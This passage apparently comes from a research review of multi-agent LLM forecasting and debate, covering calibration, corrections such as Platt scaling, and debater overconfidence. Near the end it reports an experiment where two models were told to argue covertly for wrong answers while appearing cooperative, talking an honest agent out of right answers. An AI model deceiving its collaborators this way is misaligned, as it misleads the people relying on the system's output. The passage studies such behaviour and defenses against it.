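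Deliberation had no consistent effect on calibration. Schneider and Schramm plotted the stated probabilities against how often the events happened, and the curves before and after deliberation overlapped or crossed without a clear trend. Copies with shared information showed the largest departure: after deliberation, they were badly off on questions to which they gave probabilities near 80%. But Schneider and Schramm judged the curves by eye, and 202 questions spread over several bins are too few to reveal a modest change in either direction.

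Copies may have got worse because of Gemini, whose log loss rose by about 0.05 with either kind of information. Claude's log loss fell slightly, and GPT-5's results were mixed. Each model's copies answered only about 67 questions, so differences of this size could be noise.

### Twenty agents in conversation

Argument may make an overconfident model more cautious, but so can a formula, as the earlier example with averaged advocates showed. *Why Multi-Agent Conversations Cannot Fix LLM Forecasting* (2025), a student thesis, compared the two approaches on 483 questions from Manifold.

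The thesis used six open-weight models with 3 billion to 70 billion parameters, from Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen families. None of the models could search for information. In the basic version, a model answered Yes or No, and the program calculated a forecast from the probabilities the model gave to those two words. In the conversational version, twenty copies of the model talked in pairs over four rounds and collected arguments before they answered.

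The basic forecasts were poor, with Brier scores between 0.327 and 0.445. Conversation helped some models substantially. Llama-3.1-8B improved from 0.342 to 0.275 and Qwen-7B from 0.445 to 0.319, but both still did worse than a constant forecast of 50%.

The thesis then adjusted both sets of forecasts with a formula that pulls every probability p toward 50%:

adjusted forecast = (1 − λ) × p + λ × 0.5

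At λ = 0 the forecast stays the same, and at λ = 1 it becomes 50%. The thesis used 80% of the questions to choose the best λ for each model and method, and the rest for testing.

After the adjustment, the advantage of conversation disappeared:

| Model | Basic, adjusted | Conversation, adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.221 | 0.226 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.230 | 0.236 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.240 | 0.251 |
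| Qwen-7B | 0.251 | 0.249 |
| Qwen-14B | 0.239 | 0.246 |
| Qwen-32B | 0.235 | 0.223 |

Both methods' Brier scores are close to 0.25 but not identical to it, although the thesis's online summary describes the methods as "converging to identical 0.25 Brier scores". Forecasting 50% on every question also scores 0.25. For Qwen-7B, the best λ for the basic forecasts was 0.97, which turns a forecast of 99% into 51%. If the adjustment moves both methods' forecasts almost to 50%, their scores will always be nearly the same, so Qwen-7B's result shows only that neither method's forecasts contained much useful information.

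The scores below 0.25 are more informative. If we choose the best possible λ for a set of forecasts, the Brier score becomes

0.25 − m² / s

where m is the mean of (p − 0.5)(y − 0.5), y is 1 for Yes and 0 for No, and s is the mean of (p − 0.5)². Doubling every forecast's distance from 50% would double m and quadruple s, so it would leave the result unchanged. The distance below 0.25 therefore measures how well the forecasts pointed toward the right outcomes, apart from how confident they were.

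By that measure, conversation did not improve the forecasts on average. The mean adjusted score was 0.236 without conversation and 0.239 with it, and four of the six models did better without it. Conversation made some forecasts less extreme, but it didn't make the models better at telling which events would happen.

Even the improvement in the unadjusted scores came mostly from writing arguments down. In a version without conversation, each model generated four arguments before it answered. This improved Llama-3.1-8B's score from 0.342 to 0.288, about four-fifths of the improvement it got from conversation, and Qwen-7B's from 0.445 to 0.336. But Llama-3.1-70B's score worsened from 0.355 to 0.449. Extending the conversation from four rounds to ten made no difference.

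The thesis doesn't establish how well current systems forecast. Its models are old and forecast from memory, and reading a probability from a forced Yes or No probably makes them look more overconfident than asking for a percentage would. The basic prompt also began with a sample question whose answer was Yes, which could have pushed forecasts toward Yes. The thesis's comparison with a simple adjustment has more lasting value.

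### Where are the assigned advocates?

In all three experiments, the agents could say what they thought. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov's agents criticized one another, Schneider and Schramm's tried to combine several views, and the thesis's agents just talked. No agent had to argue for Yes while another argued for No, so none of the experiments directly tests the bull-and-bear design that made adversarial forecasting popular.

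There appears to be no published controlled experiment that gives adversarial agents and an independent ensemble the same evidence and compares their calibration on forecasting questions. The closest is a system by Gorur and colleagues, which uses formal argumentation to combine the evidence its agents present for and against a claim. But the system also uses retrieval, so comparing it with a model that can't look anything up would not hold the evidence constant. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) measured the calibration of human judges who heard opposing sides, but on questions that already had answers.

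Many trading studies use bull and bear agents, but they measure performance by profit. *TradingAgents* (2024), the paper behind the popular program, reports the Sharpe ratio, which divides a strategy's excess return by how much its returns fluctuate, and the maximum drawdown, the largest fall from a peak. The system beat strategies such as buying and holding shares and trading by fixed rules, but none of those strategies uses a language model, so the comparison doesn't show what the argument between bull and bear contributed. One Sharpe ratio was above the expected range, which the paper attributes to a period with few falls in the system's returns.

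Profit is a poor measure of calibration because a trade uses only part of a forecast. Suppose a contract costs 60 cents and pays $1 if an event happens, and the event's true probability is 70%. A system that forecasts 70% will buy the contract, and so will one that forecasts 95%. If each buys one contract, each has an expected profit of 10 cents, although the second forecast is badly overconfident and its expected Brier score is 0.0625 worse. A perfectly calibrated system whose forecast matches the market price has an expected profit of zero. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov add that profit also depends on the timing and size of trades and on the trader's risk tolerance.

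Ablation studies, which remove one part of a system and measure what changes, come closer to isolating the value of particular agents. *Toward Expert Investment Teams* (2026) says such studies of individual agents are relatively underexplored in trading research. When *ContestTrade* (2025) removed the contest that selects among its research agents' ideas, the system's return fell from 52.8% to 32.8% and its Sharpe ratio from 3.12 to 1.78. However, the contest rewards agents for good ideas and doesn't assign them opposite conclusions. The paper also says that stronger conclusions would require more trading periods and repeated runs.

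The most relevant trading result comes from *Multi-Agent Debate for Explainable Trading* (2026), which tried to preserve disagreement between agents. If their disagreement fell by more than a fifth after they revised their views, the program told them to maintain independent reasoning. With three agents, specializing in the wider economy, price patterns and risk, the program gave this instruction in 97% of debates, but it had no measurable effect on trading performance. Trading performance is so noisy that it could hide a real change. Sharpe ratios in the paper's tests ranged from −2.73 to 4.38 across 17 market scenarios.

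## Forecasting experiments in which agents hold or seek different evidence

Agents that have all read the same documents have few facts to tell one another. If each reads something different or searches for itself, discussion can pass on a fact that only one of them knew, and a judge can look up whatever they disagree about. Schneider and Schramm gave their agents separate packets of facts, but the packets didn't measurably improve forecasts, so the experiment was a poor test of whether sharing evidence helps. Two systems built on these ideas have strong reported results, but in both, a simple statistical correction explains more of the improvement than the division of labor does.

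### Dealing out the documents

Li and colleagues built a system called InfoDelphi that deliberately keeps some documents from each agent. For a question with 20 documents and three agents, it works like this:

1. A keyword-matching formula ranks the documents by relevance. The top ten go into a public pool that every agent reads.
2. The program deals out the other ten like cards, so each agent also gets three or four that the others don't have.
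3. Each agent writes a probability and its reasons, citing documents.
4. Each agent receives the others' reasons and the full text of any document they cited, but not their probabilities. It then forecasts again.
5. The program averages the new forecasts and pulls the average toward 30%. An average below 30% keeps 80% of its distance from that point, and an average above it keeps only half.

One question was whether the singer Sabrina Carpenter would say "nervous" on the television show *Saturday Night Live*. Two agents forecast 68% and 72% because she had used the word in a recent interview. The third forecast 22% because any particular word is unlikely to come up in one short appearance. After exchanging reasons, they forecast 28%, 24% and 23%. The average was 25%, which the correction raised to 26%. Carpenter didn't say the word. A standard debate, in which three agents read all the evidence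 and also saw one another's probabilities, ended at 68%.

Li and colleagues tested InfoDelphi on 250 questions from Polymarket and 231 from FutureX, a forecasting benchmark. Every method used the same small model, GPT-5.4 mini, and the same frozen set of documents, so none could win by finding more evidence. The table gives Brier scores before and after the correction in step 5:

| Method | Calls | Polymarket, before | Polymarket, after | FutureX, before | FutureX, after |
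|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InfoDelphi | 6 | 0.165 | 0.158 | 0.221 | 0.201 |
| Standard debate | 6 | 0.182 | 0.165 | 0.243 | 0.206 |
| Ten runs and a supervisor | 11 | 0.190 | 0.165 | 0.276 | 0.222 |
| Average of five runs | 5 | 0.197 | 0.171 | 0.271 | 0.222 |
| Always the base rate | 0 | 0.178 | – | 0.229 | – |

Li and colleagues compare InfoDelphi's corrected forecasts with uncorrected forecasts from standard debate, the strongest alternative, and report that InfoDelphi did better by 13% on Polymarket and 18% on FutureX. When both get the correction, InfoDelphi's lead falls from 0.024 to 0.008 on Polymarket and from 0.043 to 0.006 on FutureX, and neither smaller lead is statistically significant.

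The average of five independent runs is the fairest baseline in terms of token use. The five runs read about 16,500 tokens per question, compared with 17,700 for InfoDelphi and an estimated 22,000 for debate. InfoDelphi beat their average even with the correction applied to both, by a significant 0.013 on Polymarket and 0.021 on FutureX.

This is some of the best evidence that a multi-agent system can beat an independent ensemble of similar cost. However, the prompts may explain part of the difference. InfoDelphi's prompt includes a warning that questions of the form "Will X happen by this date?" resolve "No" more often than the coverage suggests, and 77% of the Polymarket questions resolved "No". The paper describes the five runs' prompt only as an instruction to reason before answering. A cleaner test would give independent agents all the documents and InfoDelphi's prompt, but Li and colleagues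 don't report one.

### Private documents or hidden probabilities?

Li and colleagues conclude that the gain comes mainly from private evidence, because removing it eliminated most of the benefit of deliberation and worsened the uncorrected Polymarket score from 0.165 to 0.182.

But that comparison changed two things at once, because the agents without private documents also saw one another's probabilities. In another version, the agents read everything but exchanged only reasons and citations. It scored 0.1649 on Polymarket, almost identical to InfoDelphi's 0.1647. On FutureX, it scored 0.243, no better than standard debate and significantly worse than InfoDelphi. Hiding the probabilities therefore produced nearly all of the gain on Polymarket but almost none on FutureX.

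Exchanging reasons helped little on Polymarket. Agents that had private documents but never communicated scored 0.170, and deliberation improved this by 0.005, which wasn't significant.

The theory behind InfoDelphi doesn't explain its lead over debate either. In Li and colleagues' model, each document adds an independent error with variance s² for anyone who reads it, and an agent's error is the average over its documents. With 20 documents and three agents, each agent reads 13⅓ on average. The variance of the panel's average error is then 0.0625s², which is 17% lower than if all three read the same 13⅓ documents (0.075s²). But agents in the standard debate read all 20, for which the model gives a variance of 0.05s². The model therefore predicts that giving agents different documents does worse than giving every agent all of them.

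InfoDelphi's agents together have only the documents a single agent could have read, so any gain must come from using those documents better. A vivid document may sway every agent that reads it alongside the same other documents. The documents do make the agents differ, since the agents kept 72% of their usual first-round disagreement when randomness in the model's word choice was switched off.

The Carpenter question is a weaker example of this than it seems. Two agents cited the interview in the first round. Because each private document goes to only one agent, the interview must have been in the public pool, so the third agent had it too. That agent may have disagreed because of its other documents or by chance.

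Giving agents different documents can't help when none of the documents contains the necessary fact. The American football player Jaelan Phillips was traded before a deadline, but InfoDelphi had given this a 17% chance because no document mentioned trade talks. Giving agents different documents also can't help when they all misread the question in the same way. One market asked whether Starbucks would say "comparable sales" on an earnings call. The company's documents used the phrase "comparable store sales", which didn't count, but all three agents forecast 93% or 94%. The correction lowered the final forecast to 62%, and the answer was No.

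### A supervisor that looks things up

The system in *AIA Forecaster*, from the investment firm Bridgewater, lets its agents look for new evidence. Ten runs of a model, usually OpenAI's o3, each search the news and choose their next query based on what they have found. A supervisor agent reads their reasoning, picks out disagreements and runs searches to resolve them, for example by looking up a base rate or checking a claim. It then makes its own forecast and rates its confidence that this forecast moves the average of the ten in the right direction. The system uses the supervisor's forecast if that confidence is high and the average otherwise.

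Platt scaling then moves the result away from 50%, so 60% becomes 67%. InfoDelphi's correction instead lowers a 60% forecast to 45%. The two systems' forecasts evidently had different biases, so extra caution would help one and harm the other.

The report tests the parts of the system on 498 questions from ForecastBench, a public benchmark:

| Set-up | Brier score |
|---|---|
| No search | 0.1230 |
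| One run with search | 0.1182 |
| Average of ten runs with search | 0.1140 |
| Supervisor that only reads the ten forecasts | 0.1168 |
| Supervisor that searches | 0.1125 |
| Average of ten runs, then Platt scaling | 0.1076 |
| Full system | 0.1076 |

The searching supervisor improved on a plain average by 0.0015, while Platt scaling improved on it by 0.0064, about four times as much. The full system scored the same as the Platt-scaled average without a supervisor. The report doesn't make clear whether the supervisor adds nothing once Platt scaling is applied or the full system's published score leaves the supervisor out.

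A gain of 0.0015 is also very hard to distinguish from chance. The report gives two scores for a single run on these questions, 0.1182 and 0.1199, which differ by more than the supervisor's gain. It gives no significance test comparing the supervisor with the average. For comparison, the benchmark in *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) has 1,417 questions and can detect differences of 0.004. Two versions of one system are easier to tell apart than two unrelated agents, but 498 questions are still few for an effect this small.

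The supervisor that couldn't search did worse than the average because, according to the report, language models give too much weight to outlying opinions. Search may not explain the whole difference of 0.0043 between the two supervisors, because the searching supervisor could change the forecast only when it was confident, while the other one's forecast always replaced the average.

Li and colleagues in effect tested a supervisor with the restriction but no search, because their ten-run system copies this design on frozen documents. That system did slightly better than the average of five runs on Polymarket and slightly worse on FutureX. These results provide little evidence about the original system, which depends on search.

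### Could leaked answers explain the supervisor's gain?

The 498 questions had already resolved when the system answered them, so a search could return the answer even with a date limit. For example, a search about a company's share price, limited to July 2024, returned the July 2025 price from a live display on a web page. The report estimates that 1.65% of search results contained information from after the cutoff.

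Removing every result that an automated check flagged changed the Brier score by only 0.0002. Setting the forecast to 50% on every question with at least five flags changed it by 0.0007. Leaks therefore can't explain much of the system's overall accuracy.

Leaked answers could still explain the supervisor's contribution. An average gain of 0.0015 per question adds up to about 0.75 points of squared error across 498 questions, which is the same as moving three forecasts from 50% to the correct answer. The supervisor runs extra searches on the disputed questions, where a leaked answer would help most, and the report's leak checks did not cover the supervisor.

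A test on live markets in August 2025 avoided the problem. On the 64 markets that had closed by the end of the test, the system scored 0.100 with search and 0.361 without it, compared with 0.111 for the market price. This is strong evidence for search, but the report doesn't compare the supervisor with a plain average on these markets.

### When agents stop disagreeing

A supervisor that investigates disagreements is useful only if the agents disagree when they are likely to be wrong. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* points out that the meaning of a disagreement between runs depends on what made the runs differ. If they found different documents, one may have information the others lack, but if they read the same brief, the disagreement may be random.

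Berman's blog post *One Shot Is Not Enough* shows how this can change within one system. The bot, built for a Metaculus tournament, uses ten forecasters and calls a supervisor when their forecasts differ enough. At first, it planned all its searches in advance and ran them together. It forecast a 76% chance that the US Supreme Court would agree to hear at least ten new cases by May 2026, using an average weekly rate calculated from yearly totals. It missed the seasonal pattern, which Berman thought implied 10–15%.

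Berman then replaced this with a researcher that searches repeatedly and adjusts its plan as it learns. A separate call condenses the findings, which can run to 25,000 words, into one brief for all ten forecasters. Disagreement among the forecasters halved, and the share of questions that went to the supervisor fell from 21% to 6%.

Better research may have settled questions that used to divide the forecasters. But one brief could also steer all ten toward the same mistake, as Berman now worries, and then the supervisor would never be called. The change in disagreement can't show which happened. The bot's median tournament score rose by more than 70%, but the questions were different, and Berman leaves open whether the forecasts improved.

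### Three researchers, the same three mistakes

If one brief causes shared mistakes, using several researchers might prevent them. *Helpful vs. Harmful Complexity for Forecasting*, a small experiment on the blog Predictably, tested this in late 2025 on 30 open Metaculus questions. One version of a bot used a single web researcher, another ran the same researcher three times, and a third used researchers built on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In every version, separate calls turned the research into a forecast.

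The questions hadn't resolved, so the author measured how far each forecast was from the human crowd's. The measure, Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the extra log loss a forecaster should expect if the crowd's probability is right. A bot's forecast of 60% has a divergence of 0.70 when the crowd's is 5%, and the author counted anything above 0.5 as a large error.

All three versions made large errors on the same three questions. Adding researchers, even from different companies, did not detectably change the average distance from the crowd.

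A single call to GPT-5 mini, which searched and forecast by itself, made two large errors and was significantly closer to the crowd than the versions with separate roles. A single call to the stronger GPT-5.1 made only one large error. Combining the roles may help because the model can search again when its reasoning raises a new question, while a forecaster working from someone else's research can't.

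The only question that every bot got wrong was whether the United States would implement export restrictions on AI software. The bots counted a rule that the government had issued in January 2025 and rescinded in May. They overlooked the obvious objection that the question would already have resolved if that rule counted. Three researchers will keep finding the same rule, but an agent instructed to attack the forecast, which the experiment didn't include, might have noticed the objection.

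Thirty questions are too few to rule out a modest benefit from extra researchers. The bots were also scored on closeness to the crowd's forecast rather than on accuracy, so a bot that found evidence the crowd had missed would look worse. The post doesn't mention blocking Metaculus pages, so a bot could have scored well by finding the crowd's forecast there. The result is better evidence that different researchers can make the same mistake than that a single call forecasts better.

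### New evidence, a checked disagreement or the role itself

The largest gains come from finding evidence. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs*, tested a system that averages five independent runs, each with its own searches. On prediction-market questions with the market price hidden, its results convert to a Brier score of 0.052. The score worsened to 0.098 without search, but only to 0.061 with one run instead of five. An audit found undetected leaks at a rate of 1.5%, so leaked answers are unlikely to explain most of the gain from search.

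More evidence doesn't always help, though. *TimeSeek* (2026) found that web search improved every model's forecasts on average but made them worse in 6 of 50 combinations of model and time. Searching in repeated steps isn't always necessary either. When Murphy replaced repeated searches with five simultaneous queries, forecasts of data series got much worse, but forecasts on market questions didn't.

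Checking a disagreement should help when it turns up a deciding fact, but the *AIA Forecaster* results are too close to show that it does. Spending more only on uncertain questions is a cheaper way to use the same idea. *Allocation, Not Volume*, by Aboutorabi, de Rassenfosse and colleagues, tested an orchestrator that does this on 228 ForecastBench questions. The orchestrator put the probability on the right side of 50% for 80.7% of them at $0.18 per question, compared with 78.1% at $0.90 for an ensemble.

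The same experiment included a forecaster paired with a critic, which is closer to an adversarial role. The pair was right on 76.8% of questions and cost $1.67 per question, nearly twice as much as the ensemble. Their accuracy differed by only three questions, so the critic may not have done any harm, but there is no sign that it was worth the money. The abstract does not report calibration.

A single agent may also get some of the benefit of opposing advocates by tracking the evidence for both sides. After each search, Murphy's agents update a record of their probability, the main evidence for and against, and the questions still open. Without this record, the Brier score on market questions worsened from 0.052 to 0.065. Murphy removed the whole record, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from tracking evidence on both sides.

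An adversarial role could still help direct a search. When every ordinary run predicts Yes, the *AIA Forecaster* supervisor has no disagreement to investigate, but an advocate for No with its own search tool would still search for contrary evidence. None of these experiments tested such an advocate.

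## Debate experiments on questions with known answers

Researchers have tested assigned opposition directly on exam questions, mathematics and reading comprehension. They can mark the answers immediately instead of waiting months for events to happen, so they can run thousands of debates.

The results apply only partly to forecasting, where a judge who weighs every argument correctly may still have to give a probability of only 60%. In a debate about mathematics, one good argument can settle the question, and a judge who follows it should be close to 100% confident.

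Most of these experiments also measure only accuracy, but accuracy and the quality of the probabilities can move in opposite directions. Suppose a system is right on 75% of yes-or-no questions and always gives its answer a probability of 75%, for a Brier score of 0.188. If debate raises its accuracy to 77% but makes it state 95% every time, its Brier score worsens to 0.210.

### Early gains and tougher baselines

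Du and colleagues started this line of work in 2023 by having copies of a model debate without assigned sides. They and others reported that debate could produce better answers than a single model. *Multi-LLM-Agents Debate* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) points out that several of the early papers never compared debate with stronger single-model methods.

Zhang and colleagues made that comparison for five debate methods on nine benchmarks. Their single-model baselines were a direct answer, an answer after step-by-step reasoning, and "self-consistency", which takes the most common of several independent answers. The table gives our averages, in percent correct, over the seven benchmarks on which every method has a score:

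| Method | GPT-4o mini | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 74.0 | 52.2 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 79.0 | 60.5 |
| Self-consistency | 80.4 | 60.8 |
| Du and colleagues' debate | 77.7 | 54.9 |
| ChatEval | 78.2 | 62.5 |
| Exchange-of-Thought | 75.8 | 50.7 |
| AgentVerse | 76.7 | 20.5 |
| Multi-Persona | 71.3 | 42.9 |

With GPT-4o mini, all five debate methods did worse on average than one model reasoning step by step. ChatEval did beat self-consistency with Llama, but it owed its whole lead to one benchmark. (AgentVerse collapsed with Llama because the small model often broke its strict formatting rules, which says little about debate.)

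Mixing models looked more promising. On a set of programming problems, a debate among three copies of GPT-4o mini got 68.3% right and one among three copies of Llama 3.1 70B got 69.5%, while two copies of GPT-4o mini and one of Llama got 77.4%. Zhang and colleagues didn't test the same mixture without debate, so the gain may come from the mixture alone. Other mixtures did worse than copies of their best model. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) also found that adding a weak agent to a debate with a strong one can leave the group less accurate than it would be without debate.

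Longer debates don't seem to solve the problem. *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (2025) concludes that adding agents rarely hurts performance much, but that adding rounds beyond some optimum usually lowers it. It also calls the statistical analysis in this field "notably weak".

Newer results are more mixed. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues, 2026) compares debate with self-consistency and other methods by the computation each uses. According to *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026), such comparisons favor debate or other ways of combining answers at some compute budgets and self-consistency at others. However, *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) reports that agents correcting their own work in isolation did better than copies of a model debating without guidance.

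### Varied answers and trained confidence

Zhu and colleagues attribute the weak results of plain debate to the agents starting with too few different answers and, unlike people in a discussion, having no reliable way to show how sure they are. Informative confidence is one of the exceptions to the martingale theorem.

To get more varied answers, Zhu and colleagues sampled ten answers and started the debate with the set of five that had the most different answers. The share of debates that began with at least one right answer rose from 79% to 91% for a small Qwen model and from 74% to 90% for a small Llama model.

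Confidence required training. Zhu and colleagues had the agents attach a score from 0 to 10 to each answer. They used reinforcement learning to reward scores that matched how often the answers were right, and to reward right answers after an agent had read the others' answers and scores. Five agents then debated for five rounds. These are our averages over the paper's six benchmarks, again in percent correct:

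| Method | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 71.4 | 65.4 |
| Majority vote | 74.3 | 68.5 |
| Plain debate | 70.3 | 66.7 |
| Debate with varied starting answers | 74.9 | 69.5 |
| Debate with trained confidence | 75.5 | 70.9 |
| Debate with both | 76.0 | 70.8 |

Starting from varied answers raised debate's performance from below that of the majority vote to slightly above it, though not on every benchmark. This is a small advantage for a method that samples ten answers and then has five agents revise theirs four times. In ordinary debates, the variety of the starting answers barely correlated with the gain from debate (0.07 for Qwen and 0.02 for Llama).

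The larger gains, from trained confidence, are harder to interpret because the majority vote used untrained models. As a control, Zhu and colleagues trained agents to pick the best answer without rewarding accurate confidence. When both versions began with varied starting answers, the confidence reward added 2.0 points for Qwen and 0.9 for Llama. These differences are a fair measure of what confidence contributed, and they are well below the 5.7 and 4.1 points by which the full method beat plain debate.

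Varied starting answers are less useful in forecasting than on exam questions, where the right answer may be one that no agent has thought of. A yes-or-no forecasting question has only two possible answers, so a system with an advocate for each always includes the right one. Its accuracy then depends on whether the judge can tell which advocate is right.

### A devil, a critic and a judge

Multi-Persona is the method closest to a bull-and-bear forecasting system. An "angel" proposes an answer, a "devil" argues against it, and a judge decides. The method came last in the GPT-4o mini comparison and next to last with Llama. Zhang and colleagues found that it sometimes corrected about as many wrong answers as self-consistency did, but overturned many more right ones.

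On a set of competition mathematics problems, GPT-4o mini got 71.7% right when it answered directly and 51.9% right when it used a debate with an angel, a devil and a judge. If the angel was as accurate as the model answering alone, the judge must have rejected more than a quarter of the angel's right answers. The devil has to attack whatever the angel says, so the more often the angel is right, the more often the devil argues for something false.

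Zhang and colleagues attribute Multi-Persona's losses to a flaw in the procedure, which gives the angel no chance to reply once the judge sides with the devil. A forecasting system wouldn't have this flaw if both advocates wrote their cases before the judge read either. A forecasting judge also doesn't have to choose a side, so a misleading case might move its forecast by 10 points, whereas the mathematics judge switched to a wrong answer. Multi-Persona's losses are therefore a reason to be wary of forceful opposition, but we can't use them to estimate how much a forecasting system would lose.

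The best-known result in favor of assigned opposition comes from *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024). Two debaters read a text that the judge couldn't see, and each had to defend a different answer to a question about it. Hearing the debate helped the judge find the right answer. The researchers could present the two answers in either order, which guards against a judge that favors whichever side comes first.

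Advocates can give a forecasting judge much less new information when the judge has already read the same summary. The experiment by Khan and colleagues therefore gives more support for using advocates that search for their own evidence and quote it to the judge than for using advocates that reinterpret evidence the judge already has.

More recent work still gives the debaters an advantage over the judge but no longer assigns them sides. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal had a strong model propose a solution to a problem in code, logic or mathematics. A critic could then agree or disagree, and a weaker model from the same family judged whether the solution was right. In the comparison condition, the judge heard only from the proposer.

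The critic raised the judge's accuracy on logic puzzles by about 11 percentage points with both Google's Gemini models and Anthropic's Claude models. On code and mathematics, the gains ranged from 0.6 to 7.6 points, and three of the six were too small to distinguish from zero. Most of the improvement came from judges accepting fewer wrong solutions, without rejecting more correct ones. Multi-Persona's devil produced the opposite pattern. The obvious difference is that this critic was allowed to say that the solution was correct.

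A single statement from the critic worked as well as a full debate in which the two sides rebutted each other. This suggests that a forecasting system could skip the rebuttals and save most of the compute they use.

However, the judges relied too much on the critic. With one pair of Qwen models, the judge's recall (the share of cases it classified correctly) was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. Some of that drop must be due to question difficulty, since the questions a critic gets wrong are probably harder. But Elasky and colleagues describe the judges as largely "rubber stamping" the critic's view, even though the judges were instructed to check the solution themselves. The researchers suspect that critics and judges from the same model family share blind spots.

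A commenter on their post objected that this "just sounds like a scaffolded grader" and that the experiment didn't test real adversarial debate. The objection is right, but it matters little to someone building a forecasting system, who needs a good probability whether or not it comes from a debate. A more serious limitation is that the experiment didn't compare the critic with several independent judgments at the same cost.

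### Debaters who both expect to win

In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) measured how sure debaters are, which accuracy doesn't show. Ten models debated six policy motions. Each debate had an opening speech, a rebuttal and a closing speech. After every speech, each debater privately stated its chance of winning, from 0 to 100%.

Policy motions don't have known answers, and the AI judges that Prasad and Nguyen tried disagreed about who had won, but the experiment doesn't depend on knowing the winner. Only one side can win, so the two debaters' chances of winning must add up to 100%, and the average across all debaters should be 50% after every speech.

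It was well above 50% in most conditions, and it rose as the debates went on:

| Condition | Opening | Rebuttal | Closing | Debates in which both sides ended above 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two different models | 72.9% | 77.7% | 83.3% | 61.7% |
| Two copies of a model, told they are equally capable | 64.1% | 69.1% | 75.2% | 35.0% |
| The same, with each side's confidence visible to the other | 63.5% | 69.4% | 74.2% | 33.3% |
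| Two copies, told the chance is exactly 50% | 50.0% | 55.8% | 57.1% | 0% |

The debaters stated their opening confidence before reading anything from the other side. As they read the opponent's best arguments, their confidence in winning rose by 7 to 11 points over the whole debate. It rose even among copies that had been told their chance was exactly 50%.

Human debaters can also be overconfident at the start. Prasad and Nguyen cite a study in which American college debaters put their chances of winning at 65% on average. The students' estimates varied far more from one debate to the next than the models' did, with a standard deviation of 35 points compared with 8.

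Telling the models to think about losing restrained their confidence more than giving them an opponent did. When the prompt told each debater to consider explicitly why the other side could win, average confidence rose by only 3 points, from 67.0% to 70.1%. This instruction doesn't require a second agent, but it only slowed the rise in confidence, and the debaters still began 17 points too high.

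A debater's chance of winning isn't the probability of an event, so these numbers don't measure forecasting error. They do show that an advocate's stated confidence is a poor measure of how strong its case is. How much this matters depends on how the system uses that confidence. If the advocate for Yes gives Yes 83% and the advocate for No gives No 83%, averaging their probabilities for Yes gives 50%, and the inflation cancels out.

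The advocates' overconfidence doesn't cancel out if they are different models. The most confident model in the experiment had an average opening confidence of 79.1%, and the least confident had 65.4%. If they were as confident when arguing about a forecast, with the more confident one arguing for Yes, the midpoint of their probabilities for Yes would be 57%. Switching their sides would make it 43%, with no change in the evidence.

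The result is also a problem for any method that gives confident agents more influence without the training Zhu and colleagues used. Debaters on both sides grew more confident in every kind of match-up in this experiment, so weighting them by confidence would have given more influence to whichever model was more overconfident. The models are from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be less overconfident.

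### Weighting a council by its record

Stan and Napoletano (2026), in *Counting Moves, Weighing Voices*, tested an agent's past accuracy as an alternative to its stated confidence. Three fairly small models from different developers judged whether claims were true, then had two rounds in which they could propose an answer, challenge another agent's answer or concede.

The method ignores what the agents write and how sure they say they are. It looks only at which answers each one supported or opposed, and it learns from about 25 questions with known answers how reliable each agent is. In its simplest form, an agent that is right a share r of the time gets a weight of

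ln(r / (1 − r))

The three models were right about 74%, 68% and 68% of the time, which gives weights of 1.05, 0.75 and 0.75. An agent that was right only 20% of the time would get a weight of −1.39, so its support for an answer would count against that answer.

If all three agree, the weights add up to 2.55 in log-odds, or 93%. A majority vote that reports the share of agents in agreement would give 100%. Unanimous councils were right 82% of the time, so even the weighted sum is too confident, as we would expect if the models share errors or copy one another during the discussion. Multiplying the log-odds by 0.6 would bring 93% down to 82%. This adjustment, called tempering, is Platt scaling without the shift. Stan and Napoletano use it for questions with three or more options. For true-or-false claims, they fit a prior that has a similar effect.

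| Method | Accuracy | Expected calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 73.4% | 0.160 | 0.212 |
| Weighting by reliability | 75.1% | 0.016 | 0.181 |
| One model that scores arguments for and against | 78.8% | 0.165 | 0.199 |

Weighting used 25 answers that the majority vote did not, and it cut the calibration error to a tenth of the vote's. When Stan and Napoletano used the same answers to correct the vote's confidence, the vote's calibration error fell to 0.006, lower than the weighted council's. The weighting's advantage on these claims is the 1.7 points of accuracy, which no correction to the vote's confidence could provide.

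The most accurate method in the table used a single model instead of the council. The model built a tree of arguments supporting or attacking the claim, then scored them. The method was badly calibrated at first, but after the same kind of correction it also had the best Brier score. This shows that arguments for and against can be useful without separate agents to make them. It doesn't prove that one model weighing both sides beats three models in discussion, because the single model was stronger than any member of the council.

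Weighting by reliability was worse calibrated than the vote on questions with more options. Its calibration error was 0.30 against the vote's 0.26 on a three-option medical benchmark, and 0.18 against 0.09 on a four-option benchmark. The method had counted each of an agent's moves on a question as separate evidence, although an agent that proposes an answer and then defends it provides only one piece of evidence. A single tempering factor reduced the errors to 0.051 and 0.037.

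The discussion itself contributed little. On the true-or-false claims, it changed a net 17 of 4,500 decisions. It was more useful on the four-option questions, where it corrected 1.6 answers for each one it made wrong.

Discussion greatly reduced accuracy when some agents were hostile. Stan and Napoletano told two of the three models to argue for the most defensible wrong answer while appearing cooperative. The majority vote's accuracy fell to 37%. Weighting the agents' votes kept accuracy at about 74%, because the method had learned to count the two hostile agents' support as evidence against an answer. Accuracy was 93% when the researchers ignored the discussion and weighted only the agents' first answers. The hostile agents had talked the honest one out of right answers during the discussion, and weighting could not fully correct for that.

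Weighting agents by their reliability on questions with known answers defends against hostile agents only if those agents are unreliable on these questions and stay unreliable afterward. It fails if the hostile role moves from agent to agent, because an agent that behaves well at first keeps its high weight until somebody refits the weights.

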